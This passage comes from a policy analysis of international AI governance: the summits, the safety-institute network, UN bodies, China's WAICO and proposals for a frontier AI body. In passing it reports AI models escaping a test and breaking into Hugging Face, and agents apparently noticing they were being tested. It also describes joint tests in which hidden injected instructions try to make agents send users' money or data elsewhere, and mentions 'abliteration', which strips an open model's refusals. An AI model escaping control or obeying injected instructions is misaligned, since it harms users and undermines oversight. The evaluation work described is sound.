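
| Summit | Main text | EU | US | Britain | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | signed | signed | signed | signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration and Ministerial Statement | signed | signed | signed | did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | signed | refused | refused | signed |
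| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | signed | signed | signed | signed |

Before the first summit, it was uncertain whether China would accept an invitation, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy. China attended and, along with 27 other countries and the EU, signed the declaration that the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern, and promised to identify the risks they shared and build up scientific evidence about them. Each country would then write its own policies, "recognising our approaches may differ", a clause that made the declaration easy to sign. China also endorsed "human-centric" AI and the protection of human rights, though the signatories did not have to agree on what either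 meant.

On the second day of the Bletchley summit, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU met companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta to discuss working together on safety tests, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). This group did not include China. Governments have kept most of the promises they made at the summit. Britain and the United States founded institutes that test models, the scientific report has been published, and the summits have continued. But developers still decide whether the institutes can test their models.

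Six months later, leaders representing the same ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, according to the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). The next day, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the ministers promised to work out together at what point a model's risks become unacceptable without safeguards. This was the most specific promise of the summit series.

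The Paris statement set no thresholds for when a model is too dangerous to release, and governments have not agreed on any since. The compute thresholds in European and Californian law only determine which developers have duties. In Seoul, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to publish their own limits before the Paris summit. Several met the deadline and others missed it.

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, dropping the word "safety". All EU member states voted to endorse the summit's statement, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). The United States refused to sign, and Vance used his speech at the summit to attack heavy regulation. Britain also refused, but gave a nearly opposite reason. Twycross (2025), a minister, wrote to a member of the House of Lords that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance"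 and did not deal properly with national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, found it hard to tell what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. His doubt seems justified, since Britain had drafted the Bletchley text, which was no clearer about global governance.

The largest announcements at the Paris summit were about investment. Von der Leyen presented a plan to raise €200 billion for AI in Europe, and Macron announced €109 billion of investment in France. The New Delhi summit a year later also emphasized investment, and *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) put the boost at $200 billion.

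The full declaration, published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), covers skills, energy, science and access to computing power. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times. In it, governments mostly "take note of" new initiatives, such as the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools. Diplomats use that phrase when they don't want to commit themselves. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the text. Their absence probably helps explain why the Trump administration could sign it. By late February the number of signatories had reached 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

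Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on June 21 and 22, 2027. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), and the government has put Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of shaping it. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, Swissinfo (2026) reported.

### Was it right to move on from safety?

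The best argument for the new agenda is that most countries don't build frontier models. A minister from Senegal or Nepal has little influence over how a company in California trains its next model, but a lot over whether hospitals at home get useful AI, and so has little reason to attend a summit on catastrophic risk. The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, and the countries that joined may be more willing to discuss safety later if they first get something they want.

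A two-day meeting of presidents could not settle how to check whether a model can deceive its testers, but safety work continued elsewhere. The EU began enforcing the AI Act, California passed its law, and the safety institutes kept testing models.

However, very few meetings bring together leaders from Washington, Beijing and Brussels and the heads of the AI companies. If they spend the time on investment, they may not get another chance that year to discuss a dangerous model together. Amodei called the Paris summit a missed opportunity partly for this reason. Governments also need to meet to agree on common limits, but not to announce data centres.

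Events have since strengthened this side of the argument. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) welcomed the New Delhi summit as a decisive shift away from "theoretical hazards". Five months later, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. It was already doubtful in February that the hazards were only theoretical, and cyberattacks no longer are.

The number of signatures is also a poor measure of progress if governments increase it by removing anything anyone might object to. Governments can still pursue access and safety together. A country that gets computing power could also get help testing the models it runs, and the Geneva summit's organisers have left room for both subjects.

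### The network of institutes

In November 2024, institutes and government offices met in San Francisco to set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU (represented by the AI Office), France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The network can't order developers to do anything. Its founding statement, the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), sets out plans to do research, test models together, agree on how to interpret the results and help other countries take part.

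In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says they changed the name to reflect long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The British and American institutes had removed "safety" from their names earlier that year.

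The new name describes a narrower job. The institutes originally also wanted a common understanding of how to reduce risks, while measurement only shows how large a risk is. But governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on how to test it, so the change may have kept the United States in the network.

Members met in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guide to good practice, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by Britain's AISI. The guide covers how to choose a test, keep results comparable and get a model to perform as well as it can. If a model failed a hacking test only because the tester gave it poor instructions or no tools, a regulator who relied on that result would underestimate the danger.

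### How a joint test works

The network has published three joint tests. The third, from July 2025, was about AI agents. According to *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), Britain led a part on cyberattacks and Singapore a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

For the fraud and leaks part, the institutes first collected 156 tasks, mostly from public tests. Kenya wrote ten new ones about frauds such as phishing and impersonation. Some tasks were harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to someone else. A third group contained traps, such as a request to post some tweets from a file when one of them includes a password.

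The institutes then translated the tasks, and the simulated tools the agent could use, from English into eight languages. Singapore gave the tasks to two models, a large closed one and a smaller open-weight one, and recorded every step they took. Two other models judged whether each agent had behaved safely. Speakers of each language judged the same records, and the organisers kept the models' verdicts off the main marking sheets to avoid influencing these human judges.

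Human judges found that the larger model passed an average of about 46 percent of the 156 tasks in each language, and the smaller one about 23 percent. Not every failure was dangerous, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't work the tools. In English, about 30 percent of the harmless tasks went wrong because the agent couldn't carry them out. Only the larger model did best in English, so the test doesn't support a general claim that safeguards are weaker in other languages.

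The more useful finding is that the models acting as judges often disagreed with people. One disagreed in 15 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 percent. Both were usually too lenient. For example, they classified a task that involved moving money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In another case, a judge noted that the agent had begun a harmful task but still recorded an outright refusal. Using models to mark tests would save the AI Office's small safety team a great deal of time. On this evidence, the team would still have to check many of the judges' answers by hand, although newer models may be better judges.

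Some agents also seemed to notice that the situation was artificial. One created a false identity for a social security application and then said that such simulations should be used responsibly.

The test was so small that a difference of two percentage points amounted to only about three tasks, and the organisers ran each combination of model and language once. They also kept the models' names secret because they wanted to improve the method rather than rank products. The exercise therefore taught other testers a lot but gave customers no help in choosing between agents.

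*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who controlled the three tests. The institutes that led each test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya contributed tasks and translations, but there is no record of it running a model in any of the tests. Canada, a much richer country, was in much the same position, so money can't be the whole explanation. Either country may have preferred its role. The judging models made the most mistakes in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice the errors in Kiswahili but had little control over the scoring. India, where Telugu and Hindi are spoken, was not a member of the network.

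The United States, where most frontier developers are based, did not take part in the third test, which is the network's most detailed published work on agents. Adan and colleagues found no later test.

### What China's absence costs

China was not a member of the network when it began. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) interpreted the creation of the Chinese association a few months later as an attempt to join. The association has instead held its own meetings. In July 2026 it organised a closed-door discussion in Shanghai on frontier AI safety, covering evaluation, standards and cooperation, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026).

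Without China, the network's members can still test open-weight Chinese models, and the third exercise included tasks in Mandarin. But they can't see how Chinese developers test models before release, or what went wrong inside their laboratories.

Differences in testing methods may cause greater problems later. Suppose a Chinese institute reports that a model passed its test for self-copying, and the British institute reports that the same model failed. If the two used different tools, instructions and numbers of attempts, nobody could tell whether one was wrong or they had measured different things. An agreement that relied on such tests would run into this dispute almost immediately, so common methods would have to come first.

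There are good reasons to keep tests of weapons abilities from a rival. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should publish their methods but withhold this kind of material. With the same distinction, China could join an exercise on fraud that uses simulated tools and public tasks, without learning anything that would help its army.

### The International AI Safety Report

The scientific report promised at Bletchley has had Chinese participation from the start. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and a team of independent researchers writes it with administrative support from the British government. They review published research instead of running new experiments. Governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominate one expert to an advisory panel. The panel comments on drafts, and so do reviewers from companies and campaign groups, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in.

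The first full edition appeared in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. It involved 96 experts. Thirty countries, including China and the United States, nominated people to the panel. The second edition came out in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit. Two shorter updates appeared in between because the field was changing too fast for a yearly report.

Governments approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line, which is slow but makes it awkward for them to reject the findings afterwards. Bengio's team doesn't need this approval, so it can move faster and write more freely, but governments are less committed to its findings. The United States declined to back the second edition of its report, which came out anyway.

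A shared scientific text is useful even to governments that disagree on policy. A small country without its own testers gets an evidence summary that no AI company wrote. Negotiators can take definitions from the text, which would help with words like *anquan*. A government that wants to dismiss a risk has to explain why it disagrees with an expert it nominated.

The report makes no policy recommendations, however. The EU, the United States and China could all accept that frontier models are good at finding software flaws and still respond as differently as they do now. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may choose the wrong measures and those that wait for proof may act too late. More research makes this choice easier, but officials still have to decide how much risk to accept.

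### The G7 code and the OECD's questionnaire

Two days before the Bletchley summit, the G7 countries published a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. It came out of Japanese-led talks known as the Hiroshima Process. The code has 11 points, including that developers should test models for risks before and after release, report what their models can and can't do, protect the weights from theft, and help people recognise AI-generated content.

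The code is voluntary, so it needs no list of exemptions. Its introduction also includes a request that developers not use AI in ways that undermine democratic values, which China would have had trouble accepting.

In February 2025 the OECD introduced a questionnaire in which developers report how they follow the code, and it publishes their answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft.

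The OECD doesn't check whether the answers are true, but journalists, customers and employees can compare a company's published answers with what it does. A company can avoid that comparison by not answering, so the scheme puts the most pressure on companies already willing to be open.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is the only treaty among the texts discussed here. It opened for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States signed it on the first day, and Canada and Japan signed later. China did not take part in the negotiations. The treaty binds only governments that ratify it, and it takes effect only after five signatories have done so, including at least three members of the Council of Europe.

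The treaty binds governments, not companies. A country that ratifies it must make sure that public authorities, and companies working for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights. People must be able to find out when AI has affected an important decision about them, and to challenge that decision. For the rest of the private sector, each government can either apply the treaty's rules or take "other appropriate measures". The United States pressed for this flexibility, which lets two countries ratify the same treaty and treat their AI companies quite differently.

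The treaty does not cover national defence. Governments don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security either, although they must still respect international law. It also exempts research on systems not yet in use, unless a test could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An escaped agent that stole people's private data might well meet that condition, so this exemption addresses the problem in the Hugging Face case more directly than the AI Act's does.

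The treaty does little else about frontier AI. It sets no threshold for capable models and doesn't require tests for hacking or biological weapons. Governments that ratify it report to a conference of the parties, which can discuss a failure but can't impose a fine. The treaty does address the state's power over individuals, on which Jourová said Europe and China could never have a common language.

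### The forums compared

| Forum | Members | Legal force | Output | EU | US | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI summits | 28 countries and the EU in 2023; 91 signatories in 2026 | none | declarations, voluntary initiatives, investment announcements | signed all four main texts | refused in Paris | did not sign in Seoul |
| Network of institutes | nine countries and the EU | none | joint tests, guide to good practice | yes | yes, but absent from the third test | no |
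| International AI Safety Report | experts nominated by about 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | none | scientific reports and updates | yes | first edition; did not back the second | yes |
| G7 code and OECD questionnaire | G7 governments; any developer may answer | none | 11 points of conduct, published company answers | yes | yes | no |
| Council of Europe convention | nearly 20 countries and the EU had signed by early 2026 | binding on governments that ratify, once in force | duties to protect human rights when using AI | signed | signed | no |

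## Can the United Nations or China's new organisation set rules for everyone?

Neither can at present. Almost every country belongs to the United Nations, but its AI bodies study and discuss the technology without regulating it. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the Shanghai-based body that China founded with 28 other countries in July 2026, is still getting started. Its members have not announced any power for it to inspect models or stop their release, and neither the United States nor the EU has joined.

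### Two resolutions in 2024

The UN General Assembly passed two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States led the drafting of the first, in March, and China led the drafting of the second, in July. Each country supported the other's text.

The American resolution promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. It calls on governments to stop using AI systems that are impossible to operate in line with international human rights law, and to help developing countries get access to AI. The Chinese resolution focuses on that help, including training, infrastructure and joint research, which UN diplomats call capacity-building. It also calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment for AI.

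China could support the American text because it offered something to developing countries and let each government judge its own human rights record. The United States could support the Chinese text because few governments want to oppose help for poorer countries, and because it could say that its limits on chip exports were for security and not discriminatory. Both resolutions leave out military AI. Neither is binding, so each government could accept both texts and continue the practices the other objected to, which were surveillance in China and export controls in the United States.

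### The scientific panel

In resolution 79/325 of August 2025, the General Assembly set the terms for two new bodies: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is a meeting of governments. Both deal only with non-military AI.

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals, not as government representatives. After an open call for candidates, the Secretary-General proposed a list of members and the General Assembly appointed them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, so the United States and China can have at most four seats between them. This limit makes the panel more credible to countries without AI companies, but it also means few members are likely to have seen a frontier model before its release.

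The Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and the United States called the panel an overreach by the UN.

Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's preliminary report came out in July. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), summarises the findings. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China about 15 percent, and everyone else roughly 10 percent. The software tasks that AI agents can handle are doubling in size every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lag behind. The panel also documents links between severe mental health problems and chatbots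 that flatter their users.

The panel covers more subjects than Bengio's other report, including the environment, culture and child safety. Like that report, it makes no policy recommendations. The co-chairs argued that recommendations would politicise its evidence, which is a reasonable fear because one of the two leading AI powers voted against the panel. The panel also can't make a company hand over a model or its test results. In Tech Policy Press, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued that the preliminary report did not establish the panel's independence.

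### The Geneva dialogue

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. All 193 member states could take part, alongside companies, researchers and campaign groups. Ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. Participants discussed the opportunities of AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, human rights and oversight.

Tanner and colleagues report that the United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who emphasised adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. Her speech was milder than Kratsios's to the UN Security Council the previous September, when he rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. For the EU, Roberto Viola, head of the Commission's digital department, asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline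 and warned against a race to the bottom.

China's leaders have said at Davos and elsewhere that they want the UN to be the main channel for AI governance. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes a system already forming around the UN, with regional groups connected to it. Yao argues that because a few countries and companies hold most of the computing power, data and models, developing countries will keep following other people's rules unless they get a real part in writing them. At a separate UN summit in Geneva the same week, the Chinese government institute CAICT invited organisations around the world to pool their methods for testing models. If Western institutes accepted, Chinese and British testers could become less likely to get different results without knowing why.

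The dialogue produced speeches and proposals but no rules, and companies face no penalty for ignoring the proposals. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety, asked for guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, and wanted all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. He also renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons.

The consultations beforehand, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, may be more informative than the speeches. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first. This helps explain why strict rules for frontier AI would be hard to get through the General Assembly even if the United States stopped objecting.

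Brookings held a discussion two weeks later under rules that keep speakers anonymous. Several participants thought Geneva had gone fairly well, and some called it the first real opportunity for governments in the global South to shape AI governance. Others found the talks abstract and noted that the dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. If the panel's estimate of agents' progress holds, by then agents will be handling tasks about three to six times as large as when governments met in Geneva.

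### China's road to WAICO

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In it, China said that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, opposed exclusive groups that hold others back, and called for AI to stay under human control. It also supported talks "within the United Nations framework" on an international institution to govern AI.

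China's plans became more specific over the next two years. The General Assembly endorsed capacity-building in the 2024 resolution. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented an action plan on AI governance at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and proposed the new organisation. A Chinese foreign ministry official, Ma Zhaoxu, said the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Xi promoted the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders in South Korea that November, at a session the United States skipped.

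In June 2026, a month before the signing, officials in Beijing described China's new organisation as a response to the global South's call to narrow the digital divide (CGTN, 2026).

In 2023 China supported talks on an institution within the UN framework, but WAICO is independent of the UN. This is hard to reconcile with a declaration by the BRICS countries, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Yao recounts that, only weeks before China proposed WAICO, the group's leaders rejected fragmentation and duplication in AI governance and wanted the UN to remain central. Chinese officials reply that WAICO will support the UN's work. They may also have wanted to move faster than the UN can, and China can more easily steer an organisation that it designs and hosts.

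### What the countries signed

Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding WAICO in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

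Xinhua's *World AI Cooperation Organization Will Focus on Three Areas of Work* (2026) is the most useful official account of WAICO's work. The organisation's priority is capacity-building through training, joint research and exchanges on policy and technology. It is also supposed to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and encourage members to build open-source software together. Finally, it will support the UN and help carry out the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology that UN members adopted in 2024.

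Drafting guidelines, which Ma had put first a year earlier, is not one of the three. Rule-making is still included, though. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body for post-Soviet countries, lists harmonising technical standards and making different countries' systems work together among WAICO's main functions, and safe and ethical AI among its objectives.

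According to Xinhua, the agreement covers the organisation's structure, decision-making and membership. The agency doesn't explain how members will vote, who will pay, or how many governments must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. If decisions need consensus, China could block any standard that its companies disliked, but Russia or Laos could block standards too. If a simple majority is enough, the smaller members could formally outvote China. Funding could matter as much as the voting rule, since a government that pays most of the bills has influence however decisions are made.

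On safety, the official descriptions of WAICO mention no inspectors, compulsory tests, duty to report incidents or penalties. Xinhua calls it a platform for exchange and cooperation and says joining won't place "unnecessary" limits on a country's AI development. That wording leaves room for some limits, but China probably wouldn't describe WAICO this way if it wanted binding rules for frontier AI.

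### Since the signing

Eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November there were 38 founding members.

China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Yicai's *China First to Ratify Agreement on World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that three days later the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify it. He promised to get the organisation running and to focus on practical cooperation with the global South. Russia's government also accepted the agreement on November 18, according to Vesti's *Agreement on Creating World Organization for AI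 Cooperation Adopted* (2026).

Nearly four months after the signing, China was still setting WAICO up. That pace is quick for an intergovernmental organisation, and it is too early to judge WAICO's work. Meanwhile, some heads of government had begun calling for a different international body for frontier AI.

### Chinese influence or a voice for the excluded?

People who see WAICO as a vehicle for Chinese power can point out that China proposed it, hosts it and ratified it first, and that Xi called it "a major move by China". Beijing has also promised members easier technology exports. Technical standards could give China more lasting influence. If members adopted standards that Chinese engineers had drafted, Chinese products would fit their systems and competitors would have to adapt, much as the EU hopes foreign companies will adapt to the AI Act.

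The membership partly supports this interpretation. Founders include Russia, Belarus and Cuba, and Iran joined two weeks later. No Western country signed in July. But Brazil and Indonesia also signed, and both are large democracies that try to stay on good terms with the United States and China.

Kazakhstan is even harder to place in a Chinese bloc. In June it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, and three weeks later it signed the WAICO agreement. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, then praised China's leadership at the Shanghai conference. Kazakhstan and Togo also have leaders on a new UN-backed AI commission, alongside executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. These governments seem to be joining several groups, which is sensible if they don't know who will sell them AI in five years.

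One argument for WAICO is that it could help countries get technology, since most have little of it. Most countries are also outside the G7 and the network of safety institutes, and nearly all the computing power is elsewhere. According to the Brookings discussion, the withdrawal of Fable left many Pax Silica members seeking reassurance that they would keep access to American models, and some companies were turning to Chinese models because American ones were harder to get or too expensive.

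Malaysia's use of Chinese AI shows some of what China can supply. Yao describes a Malaysian company that runs its AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's open models, and a national laboratory that has adapted open models from another Chinese developer, Z.ai, for local use. Yao presents this as a way for Malaysia to control its own AI. The downloaded models do give it some control, but it still needs a supplier for its next chips.

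It is unclear what membership adds, since anyone can download these models without joining. Participants in the Brookings discussion said that China had done more for other countries by releasing open models than through diplomatic commitments. They called WAICO "more of an optics exercise" and noted that few senior leaders had signed and few African countries took part.

Whether the remark about Africa is accurate depends on what one counts. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, lists ten African countries among the 29 original signatories. That was more than a third of the founders but less than a fifth of Africa's countries. Sudan, Tanzania and Togo have signed since.

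Guterres attended the signing, which WAICO's supporters can fairly cite as a sign of acceptance beyond countries friendly to China. The next day he called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table". But he had been making that argument about the UN for years, and his attendance didn't make WAICO a UN agency or commit any UN member state to it. His term ends in December 2026, so his successor will decide how closely the UN works with WAICO.

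Both interpretations are probably right, because China will gain influence through WAICO only if members get something they want from it. So far, there is stronger evidence of what members lack than of WAICO's ability to provide it.

### A dangerous model in California or Hangzhou

Suppose a company finds that its new model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, and plans to release it anyway. The company might be in California, or in Hangzhou, the Chinese city where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based.

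| Who might act | Model built in California | Model built in Hangzhou |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UN scientific panel | can describe the danger, if the company or outside testers share the evidence | the same |
| Global Dialogue | governments can raise it in May 2027 | the same |
| UN Security Council | can order action if it finds a threat to peace, unless the United States vetoes it | the same, unless China vetoes it |
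| WAICO | no authority, because the United States isn't a member | members can ask China about it, but WAICO has announced no power to stop it |
| The government at home | can restrict access, as it did with Fable and Mythos | can order the company to stop, though its content tests don't look for this danger |

In either city, the home government is the only body listed in the table that is likely to stop the release in time. Other governments could at most keep the model off their own markets, as the AI Office could in the EU.

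The two cases differ more after release if the Californian model is closed and the Hangzhou company has published its model's weights. Copies of the Chinese model may then be running in ministries, universities and hospitals across WAICO's membership, outside Beijing's control. Even without power over developers, WAICO could tell its members which version is dangerous, help them replace it and collect reports of misuse. Its members have not announced such a service. Participants in the Brookings discussion said the United States and China might cooperate on responding to incidents with open-weight models, and thought the UN was unlikely to achieve much without such cooperation.

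The UN could still host a binding treaty on frontier AI if enough governments wanted one. Its members agreed on a cybercrime convention despite deep disagreement over human rights and police powers. The EU and China both signed it when it opened for signature in October 2025, but the United States did not. The convention took almost six years to reach that stage after the General Assembly decided to start work on it, and it deals with crimes that most countries had already outlawed, whereas governments would first have to agree on what to forbid in frontier AI.

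## Would a new international body for frontier AI work?

A new body could probably set common tests and pass on warnings about dangerous incidents, because these tasks need only modest help from the US and Chinese governments. Inspecting developers or stopping a model would need far more help, which neither government has offered. By early December 2026, Canada, Norway, Finland and the European Commission were pressing for a new body, but nobody had created one.

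### The September call

On September 21, 2026, Norway and Finland launched an appeal for tighter control of the most capable models. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three requests, each addressed to a different group:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
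- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should "explore creating" an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The request to companies is incomplete because a company can test its own models but can't make testing mandatory for its competitors. Governments would have to pass laws to do that. The request for an institution is the most ambitious of the three but has the weakest wording. The signatories don't name the capabilities that would trigger a meeting or say what governments would do once they met. Even so, a duty to convene would be useful, because the UN Security Council did not hold its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly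 capable AI until two months after the Hugging Face incident.

Leaders or ministers from 20 countries signed at launch, along with Ursula von der Leyen for the Commission. Eight of the 20 are EU member states, including Germany, which in 2023 had wanted codes of conduct without sanctions. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, put the number of countries at 21 and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among them.

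Kazakhstan signed the call about two months after helping found WAICO, the Shanghai-based organisation, so a government can evidently support both. But none of the eight countries that joined WAICO at the end of July signed the call at launch, and neither did Russia, Brazil or Indonesia.

### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada has the most specific proposal. In mid-September, Prime Minister Mark Carney backed the idea of an international body for "technology stability", modelled on the Financial Stability Board. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, then discussed it with G20 governments and, on September 22, with the G7. Solomon said the new body would evaluate AI models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

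The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from more than 20 countries, including the United States and China. It grew out of a smaller forum that the G7 set up in 1999. After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 renamed the forum and brought in China and other large economies. Carney chaired the board from 2011 to 2018.

Canada could follow the same route, starting with the G7 and widening the board later. But the comparison doesn't fit the job Solomon described. The Financial Stability Board has a few dozen staff in Basel who coordinate the work of national regulators, and it doesn't examine individual banks. A body that tested every frontier model before release would need laboratories, secure computers and many engineers. It would also need developers to hand over unreleased models, which the US government might not allow.

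Canada has not publicly settled who would belong to the board. Solomon's choice of audiences suggests the G7 and G20, and the difference matters because China is in the G20 but not the G7. On December 3 the board was still a proposal. Solomon told reporters at a cybersecurity conference in Ottawa that something had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

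### The Paris declaration

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the next attempt on November 9, at the opening of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part, many by video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

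The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. The nine companies on both lists are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia.

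| Signed | Governments, as of November 10 |
| --- | --- |
| The September call and the Paris declaration | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Only the September call | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates; also the European Commission |
| Only the Paris declaration | Britain, France, Japan, Sierra Leone |
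| Neither | China, India, the United States |

The companies' promises are the most useful part. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks. They also promised to build ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use, when the AI Act may not apply. They acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", a way of editing an open model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but promised nothing specific about it.

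Governments and companies jointly promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and build a public collection of testing tools. They also want to classify incidents the same way and warn each other quickly. Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels. They also recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders.

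Much of this depends on rules that don't exist yet. The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but an American company has few federal standards to comply with. They agreed only to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help", not to create a new organisation. The French group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, and Stanciuc pointed out that it sets no shared limits on risk. Both criticisms are right, although a company that publicly promises a shutdown mechanism will have to explain itself if its next runaway model can't be stopped.

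The published versions also differ by one word. The Canadian text lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as the areas that urgently need results. The Dutch version and the one in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification, which Washington and Beijing would find harder to accept than the other three.

### What Washington and Beijing say

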